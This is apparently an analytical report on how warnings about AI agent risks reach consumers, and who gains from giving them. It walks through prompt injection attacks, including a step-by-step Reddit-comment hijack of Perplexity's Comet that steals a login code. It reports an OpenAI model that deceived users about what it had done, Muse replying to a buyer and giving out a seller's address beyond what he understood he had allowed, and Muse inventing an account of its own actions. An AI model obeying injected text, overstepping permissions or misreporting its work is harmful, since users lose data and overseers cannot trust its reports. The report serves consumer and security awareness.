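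The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a "shared responsibility" of developers, the businesses that offer agents, toolmakers, websites and users. It notes that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user grants, and recommends matching security guidance to what each party controls. That principle is sensible, and it implies that users should be responsible for rather little. Dana controls the permissions she grants and the instructions she gives, but not the model's training, the default settings or the facts that an approval prompt displays.

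Later in the brief, the Forum, the industry's own association, concedes that approvals which people ignore or click through may "create the illusion of oversight". This admission matters because several of the warnings above depend on users reviewing what the agent is about to do. If a company knows that many customers will click through, telling them to check carefully does more to establish who was at fault for an accident than to prevent one.

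### The AI Agent Index

Users who look for evidence that an agent is safe will usually find little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents: 12 chat assistants, five browser agents and 13 products for businesses. Seven of the researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent, using public documents and product demonstrations available by the end of 2025. They did not test the agents' behaviour.

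Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. The researchers found documented outside testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Half of the agents came with a reference to a general safety framework, three times the number with published internal safety results. Nine had published capability scores. Staufer and colleagues call this pattern a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which a company describes its commitment to safety in general terms and is selective about the evidence.

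Out of eight safety-related facts per product, 60% were missing for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight. By contrast, Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection attacks. Comet had the highest level of autonomy in the Index and, once started, went ahead without the approval steps that ChatGPT agent uses for sensitive actions. Security researchers found several prompt injection weaknesses in Comet in 2025.

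These figures measure what companies publish, and a company may run tests it doesn't disclose. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* goes further than the data when it describes developers as "withholding" evidence, since some may not have had any. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and four companies gave substantive comments, so a few blanks may remain only because a company didn't reply.

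The Index also counts only tests of the agent as a whole, so it leaves out the tests of underlying models that several companies had published. Staufer and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that dangerous behaviour can come from an agent's tools and memory as well as from its model. The mailbox attack is an example, since a model that could only draft text couldn't have sent anyone a bank statement.

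*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) misreports figures from the 2025 AI Agent Index. It cites the Index for the claim that fewer than 20% of developers disclose formal safety policies and fewer than 10% report external evaluations, but the Index lists a safety framework for half the agents and outside testing for exactly 10%. The 2025 edition is still the latest on the Index's website, so there are no comparable figures for Muse or Dots.

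### What a company gains or loses by warning

A company that sells an agent has a conflict of interest when it describes the agent's dangers, because a clear warning mostly benefits customers but may reduce the company's sales. Suppose a million people pay $240 a year for an agent, and a blunt notice at setup leads 1% of them to cancel and another 20% to switch off a permission they never use. The company loses $2.4 million a year. If each unused permission carried a 1% yearly chance of a $2,000 loss, the 200,000 people who switched it off would avoid about $4 million in losses a year. The company is worse off unless it would have had to compensate victims for those losses, in which case the notice saves it more than it loses in subscriptions. These numbers are invented, and with others the notice might not be worthwhile for anyone.

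How a company earns its money also affects its incentive to warn users. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to a report in the newsletter Platformer summarised in *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). A warning that made users hesitate before each purchase would then directly reduce Meta's income. OpenAI charges a subscription for Dots, so it loses less than Meta would from a cancelled purchase, but more when a customer leaves.

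Some people who saw alerts in the HAT-Lab experiment trusted AI more afterwards, apparently because they took the alerts as a sign of a careful company. A company might therefore gain from warnings that are visible and mild. Specific warnings, such as "don't connect the mailbox that holds your tax returns", are the most likely to cost it money.

### Fear as marketing

Critics have a more cynical explanation for some warnings, which is that they help companies sell AI. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat talk of catastrophically powerful AI as another kind of hype, because saying a product might end the world makes it seem impressive. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would suit it. Apart from their target, the two charges have little in common, because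 Bender and Hanna think companies exaggerate what AI can do, while Sacks is enthusiastic about the technology.

The launch of ChatGPT agent is a good test of the first charge. Alongside its advice on prompt injection, OpenAI announced that it was treating the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and had added its strongest safeguards. It said it was doing this as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The next day, Fortune magazine covered the announcement in Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...* (2025), whose full headline referred to bioweapons but left out the lack of definitive evidence. OpenAI got publicity for a formidable product, but the headline made the product sound more dangerous than OpenAI's own announcement did.

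This was hardly a warning to ordinary customers, because they could do nothing about it. The prompt injection notice in the same announcement gave them a practical step to take. It also revealed an embarrassing weakness, that a stranger can fool the agent with a few hidden words, so it is hard to see the notice as boasting. The charge of marketing through fear is more plausible for warnings about what an AI system could do to the world than for warnings about how it could fail its buyer.

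The reply to the charge is that the people who build a system learn of its dangers first. If they keep quiet, the public can't prepare for a risk that only the company has seen, and if somebody gets hurt, people will ask what the company knew. California's suit against OpenAI, which alleges that an attack by the company's agents was foreseeable, suggests how much may depend on the answer. Critics who attack companies both for warning about risks and for staying silent leave them no acceptable option.

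A sincere warning can still be useful to the company that gives it. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. A company is unlikely to give up a finished model just to get attention, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously. But the warning also helped promote Dots, because executives reassured customers at the launch that it would run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which the company considered much better behaved.

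### What the law adds

In the United States, a company can be liable for failing to warn. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a legal summary that many American courts draw on, treats a product as defective when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe. Prompt injection is foreseeable, since agent companies have published pages about it.

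Dana would still have a difficult case. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and product liability mostly covers injury and damaged property, not a leaked bank statement. She would also need to persuade a court that a better warning would have changed what she did, and her record of approving nine replies on a train would weaken that argument. She might do better under privacy, contract or negligence law.

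Rules on deceptive claims apply to the sales pitch as well as the warning. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, said in a 1983 policy statement that a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC also cautioned that fine print may not correct a misleading headline. Under this test, a company couldn't defend the headline "you're always in control" just by showing that it had disclosed the risk of hijacking further down, because the test considers what a reasonable reader took the whole announcement to mean. OpenAI could answer that it explained the phrase straight away, by describing approvals and the option to interrupt. A promise of safety with no explanation would be easier to challenge.

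The European Union has separate rules on transparency and liability. Article 50 of its AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Under the broad interpretation in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, this duty covers someone who receives an email from another person's agent. Compliance may require considerable work, because Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied. The disclosure would let Dana's clients know that a machine had written to them, but it wouldn't warn Dana that a client's email could hijack the machine.

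A new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the EU market after December 9, 2026. It expressly includes software, and it covers the destruction or corruption of personal data as well as injury and damage to property. A family could claim for the loss if a defective agent wiped their photographs. They could not claim for a leak that caused only a breach of privacy or a financial loss. Agents already on sale by then fall under older rules, at least until their makers change them substantially.

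### Why notices grow long

Liability gives companies a reason to warn users but little reason to be brief. After an accident, a court asks whether the company mentioned the specific risk that caused it. Omitting that risk may prove very expensive, while adding a sentence about it beforehand takes little effort, so the company's lawyers tend to add a sentence for each risk. Each addition makes users less likely to read any of the warnings, but courts rarely see evidence that a user stopped reading because the notice was too long.

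American law once encouraged sellers to rely on warnings. Under a comment in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a seller who gave a warning could assume that it "will be read and heeded", and a product counted as safe if it was safe for people who followed the warning. The browser and phone studies show that this assumption is unrealistic, as do Cao and colleagues' interviews with people who skimmed or doubted AI companies' documents. The third *Restatement* rejected the idea that a warning can replace a reasonable safer design, though state courts can follow either version.

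The EU directive goes further. Its preamble rules out using warnings to make an otherwise defective product safe, and companies can't use contract terms to exclude their liability under it. For harms that the directive covers, a safer default will therefore protect an agent company more than a long list of dangers. Courts still consider instructions when deciding whether a product is defective, so companies will keep the list. But they can put the most important danger beside the relevant setting and the rest behind a link, which is roughly how OpenAI's orange shield already works.

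## Banks, security firms, rivals, the press and officials as carriers of warnings

Warnings about agents also reach users through intermediaries that don't make the agents, such as banks, security firms and newspapers. Many of them gain from what users believe. A bank wants customers to keep paying through it, and a security firm wants them to buy protection. But those with something to sell are often the only ones who have tested the agent, so users can't simply ignore them.

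### Banks and card networks

Banks reach almost every adult, and they can see things that users and journalists can't. US banks have found unvetted AI agents in customers' accounts (Hale 2026, *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*). But banks see only logins and payments, so Dana's bank would not have noticed her statements leaking through her mailbox.

On September 22, 2026, six banks warned that shopping through AI agents could increase the risk of scams, fraud and privacy breaches. They were Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and its New Zealand subsidiary, ASB. According to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), they named two dangers. An agent might ask for card details and type them straight into a website, or it might steer the shopper towards a payment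 method with weaker protection. The second is easy to overlook because many people don't know that paying by credit card usually gives them a better chance of a refund than paying by bank transfer.

In Reuters's account, the rest of the warning is mostly customers' worries that an agent will buy the wrong thing, spend too much or fall for a scam, and that nobody will take responsibility. Reuters gives no figure for actual losses. The banks also said that customers were enthusiastic about shopping with agents and that they themselves were keen to make it possible. Two days later, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) brought the story to Fox Business's general audience, but its headline left out this enthusiasm.

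A shopper who read the Reuters story would have learned about the hazard and its consequences but not what to do. The banks addressed their proposals to policymakers, and want agents to identify themselves in transactions and customers to be free to choose between services that work with one another. These changes would help banks as well as customers. Bain, a consultancy, expects banks' profits to suffer if people use companies such as Google and Apple to shop through agents, and rules on choice and compatibility would make it harder to shut a bank out. The banks were also late. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, noted that payment companies were already moving ahead.

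The banks' proposal for an audit trail could work for or against customers. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) describes a record of what the customer asked for, what authority she gave and what happened before and after payment. The record could prove that an agent had ignored her instructions, or that she had given it very broad authority, which might help the bank refuse a refund. US law generally doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave her card or login details to the person who made it, and the rule includes no guidance on how it applies when software makes the transfer.

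Card networks have more reason to reassure people than to alarm them, because they earn fees whether a human or an agent pays. Visa and Mastercard released products for managing agent risk in the same month as the banks' warning, as Adams (2026) reported in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*. A May 2026 poll commissioned by Visa found that 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, and that 61% did if Visa secured the transaction. The poll measures demand for Visa's reassurance, not whether its involvement would make the transactions safer.

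### Security firms

Security firms know how attacks work because they investigate them, but they also sell more when people are worried. Kramer (2026), the chief executive of Cato Networks, wrote in Fortune that controlling how agents interact with people, data and other software is becoming the top security challenge for companies. Readers can take his job into account because it appears beside his name, but they have almost no way to check such a ranking.

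Anecdotes are hard to check too. The Axios article *Silicon Valley's latest AI fixation poses early security test* (2026) repeats a remark by the head of an identity security company, who had heard of agents accidentally clearing someone's calendar and deleting customer records. Both accidents are believable, but nobody named the agent or the victim.

Other firms publish the tests behind their warnings. In August 2025, Guardio, which sells browser protection to consumers, published *Scamlexity*, which reports tests of Perplexity's browser agent, Comet. Guardio's researchers built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs Comet stopped or asked the user to finish the purchase, but in several it filled in the saved address and card details and bought the watch. Guardio had a commercial reason to publish the failures, but it also reported the runs in which Comet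 behaved well.

Companies that sell VPNs, which hide a person's internet traffic from the local network and internet provider, pay YouTube presenters to pass on warnings along with their ads. In *Investigating Influencer VPN Ads on YouTube*, Akgul, Roberts and colleagues (2022) searched a random 1.4% of YouTube and found 243 videos containing VPN ads. The videos had a total of 63 million views, which suggests about 4.5 billion across the site, though a few very popular videos could distort that estimate. The presenters often described threats on the internet and promised broad protection, and some of the claims were exaggerated or misleading.

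A follow-up, *As Advertised?* (2025), compared 217 people's YouTube viewing histories with their beliefs. People who had seen more VPN advertisements knew more VPN brands and believed more strongly in exaggerated threats, but their beliefs about how VPNs work had no clear link to the advertisements. Anxious people may watch more videos that carry such advertisements, so the correlation doesn't prove that the advertisements frightened anyone. If agent protection is sold in the same way, viewers could become more afraid of hijacked agents without getting better at choosing permissions.

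In *FUD: A Plea for Intolerance*, Florêncio, Herley and Shostack (2014) argued that the security industry tolerates too many frightening claims that nobody can test (FUD stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt). Claims that include numbers can also be unreliable. In an earlier paper on cybercrime surveys, Florêncio and Herley showed how one answer can greatly raise the estimate of total losses. If 1,000 respondents represent 200 million adults, each stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000, truthfully or not, adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

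Warnings that carry a university's name can also be unreliable. In 2025, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school, published a working paper with the security firm Safe Security. It claimed that AI was behind about 80% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The figure counted all attacks by groups that the researchers believed used AI, even if AI had played no part in a particular attack. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper listed, without evidence, almost every major ransomware group as using AI. It also included Emotet, malware that was several years old. In November 2025, MIT took the paper down and said it was being revised.

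Safe Security sells AI-based tools for managing cyber risk, so it stood to gain from the claim. Critics could attack the paper only because it named the groups. A vaguer claim that "most attacks now use AI" might have survived. The correction came after MIT Sloan had promoted the 80% figure to a general business audience.

### A rival's report on Comet

Rival makers have the skill to find a flaw and a reason to publicise it. On August 20, 2025, the browser company Brave published *Agentic Browser Security: Indirect Prompt Injection in Perplexity Comet*. Brave's researchers had hidden instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment.

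1. The user opens the Reddit page and asks Comet to summarise it.
2. Comet reads the concealed comment along with everything else and follows the instructions in it.
3. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address.
4. It starts a new login to Perplexity, which sends a one-time code to that address.
5. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
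6. It posts the address and the code as a reply on Reddit, where the attacker can use them to take over the Perplexity account.

The user had asked only for a summary. Brave told Perplexity about the flaw on July 25 and found that the first fix was incomplete. Brave published its findings after later tests suggested the flaw was fixed, then added a note saying it still wasn't fully fixed.

Brave said in the post that it was developing its own browsing agent, and it released an early version that December. Its motive did not affect whether the attack worked, and Perplexity could check by running the same steps. Guardio's separate tests, published the same day, also found that Comet followed instructions from strangers.

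Brave's conflict of interest matters more for what it chose to examine. A company that tests only its competitors' browsers can give readers a false impression of which browser is safest, even if all its findings are true. In October 2025 Brave described similar weaknesses in Comet and another AI browser, Fellou, and said the problem affects AI browsers in general. That is more useful than criticizing one rival, but people comparing products would still need someone else to test Brave's browser.

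### Analysts and employers

Gartner, a research company that advises businesses, told security chiefs in December 2025 to block AI browsers for the foreseeable future. Its note, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, warned that these browsers can send the contents of open tabs and browsing history to the AI company's servers, and that default settings favour convenience over security. Gartner also worried that employees would have an agent complete their compulsory security training.

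An employer that follows this advice doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the browser won't run. Blocking it is probably the most effective way to stop risky use at work, but it teaches staff little and has no effect on what they install at home. Employers also care most about their own losses. Krebs on Security (2026), a site run by a security journalist, described agents as blurring the line between "trusted co-worker and insider threat". A company would see the problem that way, but Dana wouldn't if her agent gave away her address.

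Gartner doesn't sell a rival browser, but it has a weaker incentive to urge caution. It would look bad if a client allowed an AI browser on its advice and suffered a breach, but nobody would notice the hours staff could have saved if a client blocked a harmless one. Advice to block AI browsers "for now" also needs a review date. Advice written about the browsers of late 2025 is of little use for judging products with different protections a year later, but people may still find a headline about blocking them all when they search.

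### Consumer groups and government agencies

Consumer groups have less to sell, and they raise dangers that other intermediaries have little reason to mention. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns about surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses what it knows about a person to set their price. An agent that knows a shopper's salary and deadline would make this easier. A security product wouldn't help, because no attacker is involved.

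These groups also reach people who don't follow technology news. AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* gives older Americans a first-hand account of letting OpenAI's Operator shop for a laptop, flights and groceries, and calls guardrails "essential". But Operator is an early agent, and a consumer group with a small technical staff may struggle to keep up with products that change every few weeks. These groups aren't entirely detached, either. Consumer Reports works with Stanford University on agents that would be loyal to consumers, so it has an interest in people believing that ordinary agents aren't.

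Academics can add technical knowledge without having a product to sell. NYU's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts* quotes Rosanna Bellini, an assistant professor, who warned that linking a joint account can expose a spouse's finances without the spouse's consent. Standards bodies are less clearly disinterested. The World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), by the head of the FIDO Alliance, recommends open standards for proving that a human authorised an agent. The recommendation may well be right, but the alliance already develops standards for proving who is logging in and would be an obvious organisation to write the new ones.

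Government agencies have no product to sell, and some give sound advice. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned developers that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and advised them to design systems that limit the damage. In another document, Israel's Privacy Protection Authority warned about agents with access to people's email and recommended strict cuts to their permissions. The public learned of that document in July 2026 through an exclusive on the news site ynet (Dobrovitsky, 2026), so even an official warning depended on the press to reach them.

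Officials can be careless even when they have no financial interest. In January 2026, Tech Brew (2026) mentioned news that the head of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT. Agencies also need time to agree on what to say, and the product may have changed by then. Some have political reasons to speak or stay quiet, for instance when their government is trying to attract AI companies.

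### The expert in the news story

Most of these warnings reach ordinary people through journalists. *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* (Barrett and Olinger, 2026) reached viewers of local television stations. In *Meta's new AI agent, Muse, builds a detailed profile of everyone* (2026), Komando, whose radio show is on more than 510 US stations, told readers that a friend's agent might be keeping a file on them even if they had never signed up, and explained how to limit it. Her site promotes a free newsletter of AI tips on the same page as the article, so she gains from interest in AI as well as from fear of it.

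Reporters seldom have time to test an agent, so they ask experts. The October 2026 CBS News article on trusting agents with money opens with Hed Kovetz, whom it calls a "cybersecurity expert". He says technology companies rushed agents out without enough security and advises people to be careful about what they share. The opening doesn't mention his business. SC Media's *Hed Kovetz* lists him as chief executive and co-founder of Silverfort, an identity security company. CIO Influence's *Silverfort Unveils AI Agent Security to Protect Agentic Identities* announces a Silverfort product that controls what agents can reach inside a company.

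This is a real but mild conflict of interest. Silverfort sells to organisations, so the article's readers are unlikely to be its customers, and his advice costs them nothing. He also knows the subject because he works in the business. Adding the seven words "whose company sells security for AI agents" would have let readers decide for themselves. The Associated Press story published the same day shows how easy this is, since Grantham-Philips gives Veronica Rivera's post at Georgia Tech in the same sentence that quotes her.

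Even when a story states an expert's affiliation, readers may not learn enough to judge the expert's motives. Another CBS News story on shopping agents identifies an expert only as the founder of "a New York-based tech startup", so readers can't tell whether the start-up competes with agents or protects people from them. CBS News has raised the issue of motives elsewhere. In a piece on money advice, it quoted its analyst Jill Schlesinger warning that financial influencers are "usually trying to sell you something".

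Journalists have an interest in attracting readers. In September 2026 the researcher Patrick Wardle demonstrated a flaw in Muse on Apple's Mac computers. Tech Times UK's *'I'd Never Use Muse'* (2026) called the result an "Ultimate Backdoor" in its headline and described Wardle as a "Meta Security Expert", which wrongly suggests that he works for Meta. A reader would take a public warning from a Meta employee as a remarkable admission, so the mistake made the story more persuasive than it should have been.

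The article's second headline explained that an attacker would already need access to the Mac. That matters a great deal, because malicious software on a computer can do plenty of damage without Muse, although Muse's permissions would give it more to steal. *Meta Muse Flaw Exposed Mac Users* (Gonzales, 2026) described what appears to be the same flaw in calmer terms, presented it as limited, and reported that Meta had patched it.

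### Asking a chatbot about its maker's agent

Some people will skip all these sources and ask a chatbot. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) cites a survey of 4,000 people in which 40% had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months. More than a third of those users said the advice had helped them make smarter decisions, and about the same share said so of banks' advice. People who ask a chatbot about their savings will probably also ask it whether to connect an agent to their bank.

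A chatbot can answer immediately in plain language and search for recent incidents, but its answers may be wrong. In 2023, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard 122 common misconceptions about security and privacy. The chatbots endorsed them 21.3% of the time on average, and more often when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. Current models are far better, so that figure isn't a reliable estimate of today's error rate. An agent's settings also change quickly, so a chatbot that answers without searching may describe a menu that no longer exists.

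The other concern is bias, because if Dana asks ChatGPT whether Dots are safe, she is asking a product of the company that sells them. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) tested models from five companies for several kinds of manipulation, including favouring their maker's own products, and found that some did. The paper concludes that companies designed some models to behave this way, but the answers alone can't establish that, since a model might favour its maker because its training data included more about that company's products.

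Nobody seems to have published a similar test of security advice by asking current chatbots about known flaws in their makers' agents and in rivals' agents. Until somebody does, Dana could ask two chatbots from competing companies and open the sources they cite. If both cite the same company announcement, she still has only one source.

### When the conflict is disclosed

Experiments have found that disclosing hidden motives can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had inspected the jar closely gave them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the person's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

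| How advisers earned more | Average suggestion |
|---|---:|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 |

Advisers exaggerated by another $4 when they knew that the estimators would learn of their incentive. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers did this to offset the discounting they expected, and because they felt freer to exaggerate after giving fair warning. The estimators did discount the advice, but not by enough. Their estimates were worse than those of people who hadn't been told about the incentive, and the advisers earned more.

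Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. A later experiment with blog posts found that readers who weren't thinking hard sometimes trusted a writer more after a disclosure, because they took it as a sign of expertise.

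Other results are more encouraging. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers turn down a conflict of interest, and most of those who would have had to disclose it did turn it down. This is probably the best argument for disclosure, because it improves the advice without relying on the audience to correct for bias. It helps less with security firms, because their conflict of interest comes from the business they are in.

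People can also discount a source's claims too much because of its financial interest. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked 269 American doctors to judge summaries of invented drug trials. They were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had funded its trial, and this was as true of well-designed trials as of poorly designed ones. A reader who rejects Brave's report because Brave sells a browser makes the same mistake.

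None of these experiments tested warnings about agents, and guessing the value of a coin jar for a stranger is unlike giving security advice in public, where an expert who exaggerates may lose his reputation. In a news story, the journalist also discloses the expert's business after the expert has spoken, so the expert has less opportunity to exaggerate in response. Readers at home can also ignore his advice without embarrassment. The case for disclosing an expert's business in the news is therefore stronger than the coin-jar result suggests. But knowing that an expert sells security products doesn't tell readers how much to discount his claims, and to judge that they need some way to check them.

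### Weighing a warning from an interested party

A hypothetical calculation shows when the motive behind a warning should matter. Suppose half of all suspected dangers in agents are real, and three kinds of organisation decide whether to warn about them. An impartial tester usually decides correctly. A company that sells protection warns about nearly every real danger but also about many false ones. An agent company rarely warns about anything that might put customers off.

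| Organisation | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Chance the danger is real after a warning | Chance after silence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Impartial tester | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Seller of protection | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Agent company | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |

The figure for the seller is 95 ÷ (95 + 60), or 61%, so on these numbers its warning still raises the chance from 50%. The agent company's warning is the most convincing because it goes against the company's interest, but the company's silence doesn't show that the agent is safe.

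If the seller had to publish steps that others can repeat, and this cut its false warnings from 60% to 5%, the chance that its warning is right would rise to 95 ÷ (95 + 5), or 95%, even with the same motive. Reproducible evidence therefore makes the motive much less important. The motive still matters, though, because a demonstration proves that an attack is possible but not how often criminals use it, so a seller can accurately demonstrate an attack that will almost never happen.

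Readers can't do this arithmetic with real numbers, but they can ask whether anyone else could repeat the finding, whether the remedy costs money, and who receives that money.

| Warning | Could others check it? | Does the remedy cost money? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave on Comet | Yes, until Perplexity fixed it | No | Brave, if users switch browsers |
| Guardio on Comet | Yes, though results varied between runs | Not if users simply stop the agent from paying | Guardio, if they buy its product |
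| Banks on shopping agents | Not from a list of worries | No | Banks, if customers keep paying through them |
| MIT Sloan and Safe Security on ransomware | Critics did, and found no evidence for it | Often | Sellers of AI-based defences |
| Kovetz on personal agents | Partly, since others have shown hijacks | No | Hardly anyone |
| VPN advertisements | Seldom | Yes | The VPN company and the presenter |

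The test can mislead. Some good protection costs money, and free advice can take hours to follow, as Herley's calculations about phishing showed. The overreach a warning describes may be impossible to reproduce because an agent can behave differently each time. Most users can't repeat an experiment and will have to look for signs that somebody else has, such as a company's acknowledgement that it has fixed the flaw. When Meta patches Muse after a public demonstration, a reader can believe the flaw was real without knowing anything about Wardle.

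When nobody can check a warning, readers should give more weight to what they would give up by following it. If Kovetz is wrong about commercial agents, a reader who keeps her health records away from them loses a little convenience and can change her mind later. But she has good reason to ask for a demonstration before buying a yearly subscription from a firm that cites the same fear.

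## Three warnings traced from incident to user

This section traces warnings from three episodes in 2026 to the people who might have used them. A consumer agent sent a stranger to its user's home, several governments warned about an agent that people install themselves, and OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers. All three got plenty of press coverage, but that doesn't show that anyone changed a setting.

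### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, was selling a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He let Muse handle the listing as an experiment. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, took the times of what followed from a screenshot of Muse's own explanation to Robb:

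1. The buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages.
2. At 9:27, Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!" Robb was out.
3. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.
4. Muse sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account and offered to try another day.

Robb says he learned all this late that night. He says Muse had agreed to a low price and given out his address without asking him. He and the buyer later made amends. Robb lives in a building with security, but he told Grantham-Philips that it could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

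### What Robb had authorised

David Singleton, a Meta executive who works on Muse, replied on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that in similar cases Meta had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb answered that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) pointed out that Singleton's reply didn't explain what had happened to Robb, and that Robb's screenshots didn't prove Muse had ignored a permission.

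A permission setting explained what had happened. When Robb first let Muse into his Marketplace account, where he had entered a pickup address, he gave it "always allow" permission. He thought it would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* reports that Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls", and that Robb said the company planned to make the permission prompt clearer.

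Both men can be right, because the setting allowed more than Robb realised. Whether the agent overreached depends on whether a user's click authorises what the setting allows or what the user thinks it allows. But the prompt failed as a warning, because it left Robb with the wrong idea of what the agent could do.

The setting doesn't explain every error. For another item, Muse seemingly suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error to Grantham-Philips but didn't comment further.

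Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported at the launch that Meta designed Muse to go ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised, to avoid approval fatigue. A reply to a buyer can contain an address, a price or an invitation to come over, so "reply to buyers" can be riskier than it sounds. The risk depends on what the message says, and Robb had given permission before there were any messages.

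### How the story travelled

Many people shared Robb's posts on Threads, and by September 28, less than three weeks after Muse's release, news outlets in several countries had reported the story. In India, the Free Press Journal ran Kanchwala's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address*. The Associated Press published its interview with Robb on October 19, and Fortune ran the same text that day under Sataua's (2026) headline *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*.

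The early stories relied mainly on one witness, so they didn't confirm one another. Part of Robb's account also came from Muse, including the times, which were in its message. The outcome of Meta's investigation is better confirmation, because the company defended its privacy controls but apparently didn't dispute that the buyer had come.

The warning lost some details as it spread. Kanchwala's headline said Muse had acted "without consent" and did not mention the standing permission. Freedom of the Press Foundation told its readers that Muse had failed to tell Robb about the buyer's visit, which was true while the buyer was waiting but not later that night. By September 29, *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* (Arntz, 2026) had included the most useful detail, that Robb had approved automatic replies. Someone who saw only the first version would have learned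 to worry about Muse but not which permission to check.

Robb's job probably helped the story spread. Singleton's remark about similar cases implies that other users had complained before, but Robb had an audience and knew how to present a product failure, whereas Dana might have told only her sister.

Other warnings about Muse had appeared before his story. On September 9, the day after the launch, TechCentral's *Meta’s new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026) reported that Meta had released Muse despite objections from staff, who said it had got around guardrails and exposed users' photos. Zetik's *Meta's Muse Draws Privacy Criticism After 900,000 Downloads in 1 Week* (2026), a summary of Wired's reporting, said that Muse repeatedly pushed testers to connect email, bank accounts and documents. Both reports appeared before the keyboard sale, but nobody has said whether Robb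 saw them.

### A second story that may be wrong

In the same week, the Inc. columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had read private messages on his Mac without permission. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that this was possible only if a user had switched on both Apple's Full Disk Access and a connector in Muse. Aten said he had granted neither.

Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested the claim. Reece makes a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside Apple's "sandbox", which confines an app to its own files. He added code to his app that tried to read the messages database, and the Mac blocked it. He then tried to reach the database through another app that had access, and the Mac showed a permission request that he thinks Aten would have noticed. He concluded that Muse almost certainly can't read the database without permission, although he couldn't reconstruct what had happened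 on Aten's computer.

Muse had added to the confusion by inventing an explanation when Aten asked what it had done. This is a reason to be cautious about any agent's account of its own actions, including the timeline Muse gave Robb.

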